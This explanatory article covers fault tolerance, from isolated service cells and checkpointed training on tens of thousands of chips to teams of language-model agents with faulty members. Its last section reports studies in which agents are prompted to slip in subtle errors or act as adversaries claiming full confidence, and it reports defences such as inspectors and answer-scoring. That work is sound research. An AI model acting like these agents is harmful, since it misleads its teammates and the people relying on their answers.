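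Dividing a service into isolated cells limits the harm from faults that get through. Each cell has its own machines and serves some of the customers, so a fault in one of ten equal cells affects about a tenth of them. AWS's regions work partly like this. During the October outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. But the isolation was incomplete. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, used a function in Northern Virginia to look up groups of users, so some customers in all other regions could not run queries.

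Isolation is expensive because cells cannot share spare machines. By the first section's arithmetic, 100 servers that are each down 10% of the time almost never fall below 80 working ones. If they are split into ten cells of ten, and each cell needs eight working servers, at least one cell is short about half the time. Cells therefore make failures that affect everyone rarer, but failures that affect a few become frequent unless the operator buys more spares. Copies in several regions cost even more, and InfoQ reports that AWS customers debated after the outage whether to pay for them.

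When automation fails, people need a way to take over. AWS's engineers had to manually restore the address, limit the load on the managing servers and switch off the automatic removal of equipment. They also had to repair some of their internal tools before recovery could proceed. A manual fallback therefore has to work without the service it is meant to restore, and staff have to practise using it. Practice takes time away from other work, and even well-prepared people are slower than software. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, which kept a few flights moving but could not replace a system that normally checks in thousands of passengers an hour.

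## Training an AI model on chips that keep failing

A web service can lose a server and still answer most of its users. But a large AI model is usually trained on tens of thousands of chips working in step on a single calculation, so when one chip stops, the rest stop too.

### Why one failed chip stops the rest

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model predicts text better, and it proceeds in steps:

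1. The system divides a batch of text among groups of chips.
2. Each group calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in every parameter that would improve predictions on its share of the text.
3. The groups add their gradients together.
4. Every group changes its parameters by the same amounts, and the next step begins.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a group holds only part of it. If one chip stops, its group cannot finish its gradient. In synchronous training, all the other groups then wait for that group at the third stage. The job is a k-out-of-N system in which $k$ equals $N$, so every chip is a single point of failure.

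To avoid starting over after a failure, the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to continue. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a modest-sized job that ran on 480 GPUs in 60 machines, with four more machines in reserve, and had hardware problems almost every week. Each time, the team swapped the failed machine for a spare and relaunched the whole job from the latest checkpoint.

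A failure therefore costs the time to restart plus the work done since the last checkpoint, which the chips have to repeat. Frequent saving reduces the repeated work but takes time itself. If a save takes time $w$, the job saves at intervals of $\Delta$, and failures come once every $M$ on average, the share of time lost to saving and repetition is roughly

$$\frac{w}{\Delta} + \frac{\Delta}{2M}$$

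because a failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = \sqrt{2wM}$. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* builds this rule into a formula for effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. Suppose that saving and restarting take five minutes each. With a failure every 7.9 hours, which Meta measured for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, the job should save about every 69 minutes and makes progress 85% of the time. With a failure every 1.8 hours, Meta's projection for 16,384 GPUs, it should save every 33 minutes, and effective training time drops to 70%. Cutting the save to half a minute would bring it back up to 86%.

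### What interrupts a training run

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times over 54 days, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Staff had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused nearly two thirds of the unexpected stops. Individual chips were still quite reliable, since 419 failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days is an average of one per chip every 5.8 years.

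Despite the interruptions, Meta reported more than 90% effective training time. If that held throughout the 54 days, each interruption delayed training by less than 17 minutes on average. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with broken hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In 17% of them, engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. About 72% were failures that produced a clear error message, which usually led to the cause within 15 minutes. The remaining 11% gave no clear signal, and in most of these the job hung. The usual software detects a hang only after 30 or 60 minutes without progress.

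The same symptom can also have different causes. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's largest jobs in one month, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Searching for the exact cause keeps thousands of GPUs idle, so ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines when it cannot quickly identify the faulty one. This requires enough spare machines to replace the group. With this approach, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached an effective training time of up to 97%.

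### When recovery takes longer than training

By 2026 Meta was preparing to train on about 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that synchronous training still worked well on about 32,000, making progress 95% to 97% of the time. At 100,000, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Repeating the steps since the last checkpoint would reduce that share further.

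Recovery is slow partly because the chips have to reconnect to each other, which takes longer when there are more of them. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart also takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to load data and prepare its programs. A larger job fails more often and takes longer to recover, much like the robot swarm that needed more time to escape a failed member as it grew.

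A failed chip is hard to find because a hung job leaves thousands of healthy chips waiting for each other. Meta's software collects records from every GPU and traces which chips are waiting for which until it reaches one that isn't waiting for any other. Engineers tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and produced a short list that included it in the rest.

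Some failures leave the hardware usable, and faster recovery can reduce the time they waste. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a report that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. Their system keeps the model's parameters in memory that belongs to a separate program, so they survive when the training program crashes. A standby copy of the training program on the same machine then takes over without loading a checkpoint or repeating finished steps. If a chip breaks, the job still needs a replacement and a checkpoint. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing methods. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs that included only failures that leave the hardware usable, effective training time was over 95%.

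### Losing one replica at a time

Salpekar and colleagues instead kept a failure from affecting most of the chips. They divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text, and the replicas exchange gradients after every step. If a chip fails, only its replica goes offline. The others wait for up to a minute, drop it from the exchange and continue with eleven twelfths of the chips.

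With more, smaller replicas, each failure would remove less capacity, but every replica has to fit the whole model in its memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

The failed replica has to catch up before it can rejoin. Suppose it had completed step 95 when it failed, and returns as the others begin step 100:

1. The replicas compare their step numbers through a coordinating service, which itself runs on several machines that have to agree.
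2. The healthy replicas calculate their gradients for step 100. Meanwhile, the returning replica copies their parameters as they stood after step 99.
3. At the end of the step, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients, and the returning replica contributes a zero for every parameter.
4. All the replicas receive the same total and make the same change to the same parameters. They now match, and they carry out step 101 together.

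For example, suppose three healthy replicas contribute 2, 4 and 6 for some parameter and the returning one contributes 0. All four receive the sum, 12, so the returning replica gets the correct value without having done any of the work.

In training, the parameters stay fixed for the 20 seconds or so of a step, which is normally long enough to copy them. Catching up is harder for a database server that has missed some withdrawals. It can copy the other servers' balances, but those keep changing while it copies, so it then has to process the withdrawals made in the meantime. Operators often have to slow the other servers down to let it catch up.

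A training run can also leave out some of its work, whereas a bank cannot skip one withdrawal in twelve. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and making the sample one twelfth smaller makes the estimate only slightly noisier. In Meta's system, the missing text is only delayed, because the returning replica resumes its own share where it stopped.

### Checking the rise to 80%

According to Salpekar and colleagues, the replicas cut the time that all chips stand still from 10 minutes per failure to 3, which raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. A three-minute stall every 18 minutes would by itself leave 83%. The lower figure also accounts for the missing replica, which needs the full 10 minutes to recover, so for 7 minutes only 11 of the 12 replicas are at work:

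$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but this must be a misprint, because it would give 68%.

The three-minute figure is less certain. In the one test at full scale, the engineers shut down a replica, and the others took about three minutes to deal with the loss. When the replica rejoined, it delayed training by roughly another 100 seconds. Together, the stalls total nearly five minutes, which would put effective training time at about 72%. The engineers traced a minute and a half of the delay to a software bug and a system that smooths out power use, and later found a solution to each. Without that minute and a half, the total would be close to three minutes, but they had not yet been able to repeat the test.

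A failure every 18 minutes may also be too pessimistic. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate gives a cluster of 100,000 GPUs about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Other figures from Meta, scaled up in the same way, lie in between or close to one end:

| Where Meta measured the rate | Failures a day per 1,000 servers | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
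|---|---|---|
| General research cluster, older GPUs | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Vision research cluster, older GPUs | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

The older research cluster's failure rate would give almost exactly 18 minutes, so the estimate may come from there, although the paper attributes it only to Meta's studies and production data. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might also fail more often than expected from its size alone, because it spans several buildings and needs network equipment that smaller clusters don't need.

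The benefit of replicas depends on the assumed failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary synchronous training would be effective 80% of the time, and replicas with a three-minute stall would raise that to 93%. This is still a large gain on a cluster of this size, but about a third of the gain Meta reports.

All these calculations are based on evenly spaced failures. If failures instead occur at random, averaging one every 18 minutes, there is a 43% chance that another occurs during a ten-minute recovery, and two replicas may then be missing at once.

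Few companies can afford to train a full-size model twice to test whether frequent losses harm the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated for a while after each loss, but by the end they saw no clear difference from undisturbed training, either in the training measure or on four test sets. Making smaller changes to the parameters while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. The results are reassuring about the method, but Meta designed it for 100,000 GPUs, about 390 times as many as in these tests.

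### Learners that train independently

Meta's replicas still exchange gradients after every step, so each failure briefly stops them all. Google DeepMind removed this dependence in April 2026. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own text, and let each one train at its own speed. The copies drift apart, and a central program called the synchroniser repeatedly pulls them back together:

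1. The system divides the parameters into 24 fragments. At each step one fragment is due for merging, so every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps.
2. The synchroniser waits until a quorum of learners has reported. In most of the experiments a single learner was enough.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
4. It merges the available versions of the fragment and sends the result to the learners, which have continued training in the meantime. They replace their own version with the merged one.

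If a network link breaks, a database with a quorum of one could approve a withdrawal of the same money on each side. Learners that lose contact also end up with conflicting parameters, but the synchroniser can average these into a usable model, whereas averaging two bank records would be useless.

A learner that has done more work gets more influence on the result. Its weight is

$$\text{tokens processed} \times \frac{\text{tokens processed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

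where a token is a short piece of text. Say that learner A takes 24 steps of 1,000 tokens each since the last merge. Learner B is half as fast and takes 12 such steps. Learner C has lost half its chips, so it takes 24 steps of only 500 tokens. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. B and C have read the same amount of text, but C counts for half as much because it based each step on a smaller sample.

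In a test with two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, waiting for all eight learners left the chips idle 16% of the time. Using a quorum of one with no grace window eliminated the idle time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges then included only one learner. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0, still with no idle time.

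Researchers studied failures by applying chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults, to a simulated cluster. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which at 1.2 million chips means a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. With elasticity, a job can drop the failed chips and continue on the rest after a short pause.

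| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job without elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One job with elasticity | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips withstand failures as well as one elastic job with 150,000, because each learner has 150,000 chips and loses time only to its own failures. In the simulation of this eight-learner setup, at least one learner was always training, even though the cluster lost 12% of its time.

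The team only simulated the million-chip cluster, and trained on thousands of real chips at most. Whenever the simulation lost some chips, they removed a matching share of the training data from that step. This tests how well a model learns when its learners keep dropping out, but not how a network of a million chips would behave. The simulation draws chip failures at random, so it doesn't include a power cut that takes out a whole building. On the other hand, its chips fail nearly six times as often as Llama 3's did. The percentages also can't be compared with Meta's, because the simulated job reorganises itself in tens of seconds instead of ten minutes.

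The synchroniser could be a single point of failure. Douillard and colleagues run it on ordinary processors, which they consider much more stable than AI chips, and split it into as many parts as there are learners. A part keeps running when its learner fails. The system also saves consistent checkpoints of the learners and synchroniser together, and can restart from them. Since learners never wait for the synchroniser, they should be able to keep training through a short interruption, though they would drift further apart. The simulated failures affect only the AI chips, so the 88% figure doesn't show how often the synchroniser might fail.

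The models performed well despite the failures. Douillard and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using eight learners and simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. The results were more mixed after further training to make the models more useful. The model from the failure-prone run scored 18.3 on a test of knowledge, against 21.4 for ordinary training, but 28.7 against 23.8 in mathematics. The same method without failures scored 35.4 in mathematics, so individual results vary too much for small differences to mean much. The largest models in these experiments had nine billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.

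### Chips that calculate wrongly

Both designs handle chips that stop, but a chip can also return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is a Byzantine failure, and extra replicas offer little protection because they average their gradients instead of voting on them. If eleven replicas contribute 0.01 to a parameter's gradient and a faulty one contributes 1,000, the average is about 83. All twelve then apply the same bad change, and the next checkpoint saves it. Wan and colleagues point out that this spread also hides where the error began.

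Silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected stops in Llama 3's training. In the later job on 32,000 GPUs, Meta counted 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, from either silent corruption or results that were no longer valid numbers. At ByteDance, invalid numbers made up only 0.3% of incidents, but its count covers every training job on the platform, including small ones, and that category would not include wrong results that were still valid numbers.

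Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven of roughly 4,000 servers. These servers were defective and failed repeatedly, so removing one prevented several later failures. Finding a defective server took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to values above ten million. The engineers looked up which server was responsible for that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

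They also developed a test that does not depend on such a visible trace. A server runs a short piece of training on fixed data, with every optimisation that could make results differ between runs switched off. Healthy hardware must then produce identical checkpoints every time, so a checkpoint that differs points to a faulty machine. A short test can still miss a defect that appears only occasionally. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one such fault.

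A model can still train successfully on a chip with an undetected defect. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, each time imitating one permanently defective chip. They took the error patterns from detailed simulations of the chip's circuits and used only errors that its built-in protection would miss. Depending on the setup, between 57% and 76% of the runs produced a model as good as one trained without faults. Errors that affected no more than one training step in a hundred did not measurably worsen the model's final score.

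The way a chip stores numbers strongly affected the results. In the smaller of the two models, 42% of runs with an 8-bit format crashed and only 0.5% produced a noticeably worse model. With one of the two 16-bit formats, 17% crashed and 11% produced a worse model. A crash is arguably better than a worse model because somebody notices it.

The damage also depended on where the error occurred. When an error affected only the gradient that a chip was about to share, combining that gradient with those of 15 healthy chips diluted the error. Errors earlier in the calculation passed through the rest of the chip's work before the gradients were combined, and did much more damage.

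Tyagi and colleagues also found runs in which the usual measure of progress looked normal throughout while the parameters moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Some of these models later did worse on reading tests. Engineers would miss such a defect if they relied only on that measure and the standard check for invalid numbers. The models had at most 355 million parameters, about a thousandth of Llama 3's size, and one faulty chip in 16 is a far larger share than one in 100,000. A bigger cluster would dilute some errors more but also contain more defective chips.

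## Teams of language-model agents with faulty members

An agent is a language model that is connected to tools or other models and takes a series of actions towards a task. Developers often give a team of agents a single task, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. A faulty agent often gives a wrong answer that looks as good as a right one, as a defective chip can, and seldom stops responding. In a training run, the other chips add a defective chip's wrong number to their total, but an agent can check a teammate's answer and reject it. Researchers have been testing how well such checking protects a team.

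A fault does the least harm when agents don't need each other's results. When Anthropic had a group of agents search software for security flaws, an agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' work. Large software projects are harder to coordinate because the parts that different agents write depend on each other. In robot swarms, too, faults did less harm when robots could work alone than when they relied on a chain of neighbours.

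### How a team reaches an answer

In most of these experiments, a team answers a question as follows:

1. Each agent answers on its own.
2. Each agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and revises its own. Its neighbours are the agents whose messages reach it, which may be the whole team or only one or two members.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a few rounds.
4. The team adopts the answer that most agents give, or a lead agent reads the answers and decides.

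Discussion can correct a mistaken agent, but it can also spread the mistake to agents that were right. A lead agent is a single point of failure. A vote avoids that, but it only confirms a mistake that most of the team has already accepted.

### Agents that answer at random

In *ResMAS* (January 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested teams whose members sometimes answer at random. They drew 30 random layouts with different numbers of agents and links, and gave each team problems about legal chess moves. In every round, each agent gave a random answer with probability $p$, which the researchers raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as $p$ rose, but the teams stayed well ahead of a single agent.

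To compare teams, they defined resilience as the area under this accuracy curve, divided by the accuracy without faults:

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

Here $F(p)$ is the accuracy at error rate $p$. A team unaffected by faults would score 1. A single agent whose random answers were always wrong would score 0.5, because its accuracy would fall in a straight line to zero. The score measures only how much accuracy survives, so an inaccurate team can still score well. One ten-agent chess team in the paper had a resilience of 0.81 but was right only 41% of the time.

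In the 30 random layouts, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to design better layouts, and used another to write instructions for each agent. They tested the resulting teams with agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Doubling these teams from 10 agents to 20 raised resilience from about 0.81 to 0.85 in mathematics and by a similar amount on general-knowledge questions, but made no difference in chess. Tripling the links changed resilience by between −0.02 and +0.03. Teams with random layouts gained more from extra members. Doubling their size raised resilience in mathematics from 0.75 to 0.83.

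In mathematics, good instructions seem to matter more than good links. G-Designer, a rival method, arranges the links, but its only instruction to the agents is to try their best. Its ten-agent teams scored 0.53, while random layouts with carefully written instructions scored 0.75. The order was reversed in chess, where G-Designer scored 0.74 and the random layouts scored 0.68.

These experiments test agents that give wrong output rather than agents that go missing. A missing agent casts no vote and misleads nobody, though its teammates may waste time waiting for it. Random answers are a mild kind of wrong output because they seldom agree. Suppose six of ten agents pick at random among ten options and the other four give the right answer. In a simple vote, some wrong option matches or beats those four votes only about 1% of the time. If the six faulty agents all chose the same wrong option,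 that option would win every time.

### One faulty member in different layouts

Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied errors that are harder to spot in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (August 2024). They took six existing team designs with two to five agents each, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and made one agent faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or intercepted its messages and inserted errors into a fifth of the lines. They did not tell the other agents that a teammate was faulty.

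| Layout | How the agents work together | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A lead agent receives the work of agents that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The team structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault. In a linear team, one agent writes the code and the next tests it, so no agent has a second version to compare it with. In one of the hierarchical teams, two agents debate the same question and a judge chooses between their answers. Much of the hierarchy's advantage may therefore come from having two agents do the same job.

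The comparison also favoured hierarchies because the faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as a debater, and never the judge. A faulty judge could reject every correct answer. The six teams differed in size and roles as well as in layout, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout. It gives good reason to have an agent compare several answers, but only weak evidence that a leader makes a team safer.

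Faults did the most damage in programming, where performance fell by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in mathematics and about 5% in translation and in judging texts. One wrong line can break a whole program, but a translation with one awkward sentence is still useful. More capable models could also do more damage as faulty agents. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to have it make errors that others would miss, performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, which followed those instructions better.

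The researchers tried two remedies: instructing every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and adding an inspector that reviews and corrects messages between agents. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable teams. However, the inspector was free of faults, and a faulty one could corrupt every message it handled.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

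*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) reported that teams of seven language-model agents could still answer well when six were malicious. By the $3f+1$ bound, a group of seven can tolerate only two Byzantine members, so the two results would contradict each other if they addressed the same problem.

The six "malicious" agents were simply weaker, running on GPT-3.5-turbo while the normal agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The prompts printed in the paper contain a request for helpful answers and no instruction to deceive. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong.

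Even so, the weaker agents were often right. In the mathematics test with every agent connected to every other, 63% of the agents had the correct answer before any discussion. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six were right about 57% of the time, which is more help than real traitors would have given the team.

The safety test is better evidence that agents can learn from a capable teammate. Its questions often sound dangerous but are harmless, and only 27% of the agents in the fully connected team handled them properly at first. After discussion 74% did, and the team got eight of the ten questions right. The layout mattered a great deal. In a star, where all messages pass through one central agent, the team got nine right with the strong agent in the centre, but only one with a weak agent there.

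These results don't contradict the bound, which concerns agreement between honest members who cannot check the facts for themselves. An agent can solve a mathematics problem alone and ignore six wrong answers, but a lieutenant cannot work out what order his commander gave. When there is only one honest member, agreement in the bound's sense is automatic because there is no other honest member to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the answers were correct, which depends on how well the agents can solve and check the problem.

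They also proposed giving more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and the others adopt answers from more confident neighbours. In another, software estimates confidence from the model's internal calculations. The second version, tested on two Llama models with eight billion parameters, chose the right answer to every question in every layout. It did so in a star with a weak agent in the centre even though only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer.

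A dishonest agent can claim any confidence it likes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) tested teams in which adversaries sent wrong answers from a weaker model and always claimed full confidence. It compared the method based on stated confidence with a new one, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to three answers that it rates below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The table shows how often the strong agents were right in teams where everyone could talk to everyone.

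| Strong model and task | Members of the team | Before discussion | After, trusting stated confidence | After, scoring answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 mathematics problems | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-5, 30 common-sense questions | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 adversary | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition mathematics | 4 strong, 3 adversaries | 100% | 10% | 93% |

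When answers came with stated confidence, one liar misled nearly the whole team. Scoring the answers prevented most of the damage, even with three adversaries among seven agents. The bound for seven agents is two adversaries, but these agents could again check the answers themselves.

In the last row, though, discussion did more harm than good. The four strong agents were always right and formed a majority, so a vote without discussion would have been correct every time. Discussion did help smaller models. On a larger set of mathematics problems, strong agents running on Qwen3-4B improved from 68% to 72%, and weak ones running on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 42% to 55%.

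This protection raises the number of model calls from seven, when seven agents answer once and vote, to 91 after six rounds of scoring and revising. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours. The adversarial agents in their experiments only repeated ordinary wrong answers, and one that wrote a persuasive false proof might mislead the others more effectively.

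### A vote after every step

In a long task, even rare mistakes add up. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues dealt with this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) by having agents vote on every step before starting the next.

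Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. The system works like this:

1. A program tells an agent where the disks are and asks for the next move only.
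2. It asks the same question again, each time with a fresh call to the model, until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.
3. It throws out suspicious answers, such as badly formatted ones, because a slip in the format may be a sign of confused reasoning.
4. It makes the winning move and starts again from the new position.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the other way round, produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

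$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps. The next table gives the chance, from the formula, of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

| Lead required, $k$ | Each vote right 99% of the time | Each vote right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 0% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 14% |
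| 8 | nearly 100% | 98% |

Voting on each move takes a modest amount of extra computation. A lead of four takes just over four votes per move on average if each vote is 99% reliable, and a lead of eight takes about ten if each is 90% reliable. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because an agent that is right 99% of the time at each move would almost never produce a correct solution.

Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without error, using relatively small models that had no special training in reasoning. Like von Neumann's restoring stages, each vote removes errors before they can reach the next step. An ordinary program counts the votes, so the system largely avoids the problem von Neumann faced, that the part counting the votes could itself fail.

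The method needs a task that someone can divide in advance into very small steps, with answers that software can compare. The right answer to every step must also be more common than any wrong one. Towers of Hanoi fits these conditions unusually well, but a short conventional program can also solve it. Writing a report or designing a product has no such list of steps, and two good answers may differ in every word.

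Voting also makes errors more likely on steps where a model tends to make the same mistake. If 60% of its votes on a step go to the same wrong move, a rule that accepts the first move to lead by four votes will choose that move 84% of the time. One such step is enough to ruin a million-move solution.

### When different models make the same mistake

Different models may share misconceptions, so using several of them may not solve this problem. Suppose every agent in two teams is wrong on 10% of questions. In the first team, the errors are independent. In the second, 5% of questions mislead every agent into the same wrong answer, and the agents err independently on the rest, often enough to bring each agent's total to 10%.

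| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each agent's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

This is the beta-factor model with $\beta = 0.5$, and a team of five is already close to the floor of 5%.

Real language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random choice among the nine wrong options would produce, to 100%. Some of these questions may have had a wrong answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they were.

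*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (June 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using one data set with 349 models and another with 71. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time. These pairs are extreme cases, but more accurate models generally agreed more on their errors, so a team of the best available models may be less diverse than it looks.

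In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested how shared errors affect voting. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often overruled a correct model.

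Shared errors are so harmful because they put votes behind the same wrong option. If six of 15 models are right and the other nine spread evenly over three wrong options, the right answer wins with six votes to three for each wrong option, but it loses by nine votes to six if all nine choose the same wrong one. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, however, because a team that had to choose one model before the test, without knowing which was best, might have chosen a worse one.

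As with the students' programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment, mixing models can still reduce errors, but by much less than if the errors were independent. Checking an answer against something outside the team, such as a legal text or the result of running a program, offers protection that another agent's opinion may not.

### Larger teams that split into camps

Extra agents can also bring new evidence if each one sees something different. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied such teams. Each agent sees one sixteenth of a hidden flag, and the team has to identify the country from 28 possibilities. In the main experiment, the agents talk in pairs. One agent tells another which country it would choose and why, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it received.

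With GPT-4o, the average share of agents that ended up with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The researchers ran about 40 games at each group size and classified the outcomes. The table gives ranges because they tried different cut-offs for what counts as a consensus or a camp. The remaining games ended with more scattered opinions.

| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split into camps |
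|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Small groups often agreed on the wrong country, while large ones more often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. For example, a red-and-white piece of the French flag could also come from Peru's. The change was gradual, with no jump at 16. With only 40 games per size, the difference between 50% and 40% is four games, so the best size could easily be somewhat smaller or larger.

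Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern by how much evidence each group has. In their model, some pieces of the flag point firmly to the right country, some point firmly to a rival, and the rest are unclear. Agents with a firm piece keep their opinion, and the others copy what they hear. Suppose that 29% of pieces point to the right country and 16% to the rival. Then the chance that nobody in the group has a firm piece for the right country is

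$$(1-0.29)^N$$

This falls from about 25% for four agents to 0.4% for 16, but the chance that at least one agent has a firm piece of evidence for the rival rises from 50% to 94%. Such an agent keeps repeating its mistake and wins over some of the unsure agents. This explains why wrong agreement becomes rarer and splits more common, but it does not fully explain why 16 is the best size. With fixed shares of evidence, the model predicts no best size for average accuracy. With the shares the researchers measured in each game, it predicts a best size of 32.

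Corrections also have less effect in a large group. In another test, the researchers replaced one agent's piece in a group of eight with a much clearer one, and average accuracy rose by 40%. Replacing the same proportion of pieces in a group of 128 raised it by only about 17%.

In July, NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) cited the peak at about 16 agents in advising companies to keep their agent teams within an optimal size range. Pavlova and Tanaka themselves warn against drawing conclusions about working systems from this game. They also suggest that a split can be safer than a false consensus, because a divided group still contains members with the right answer.

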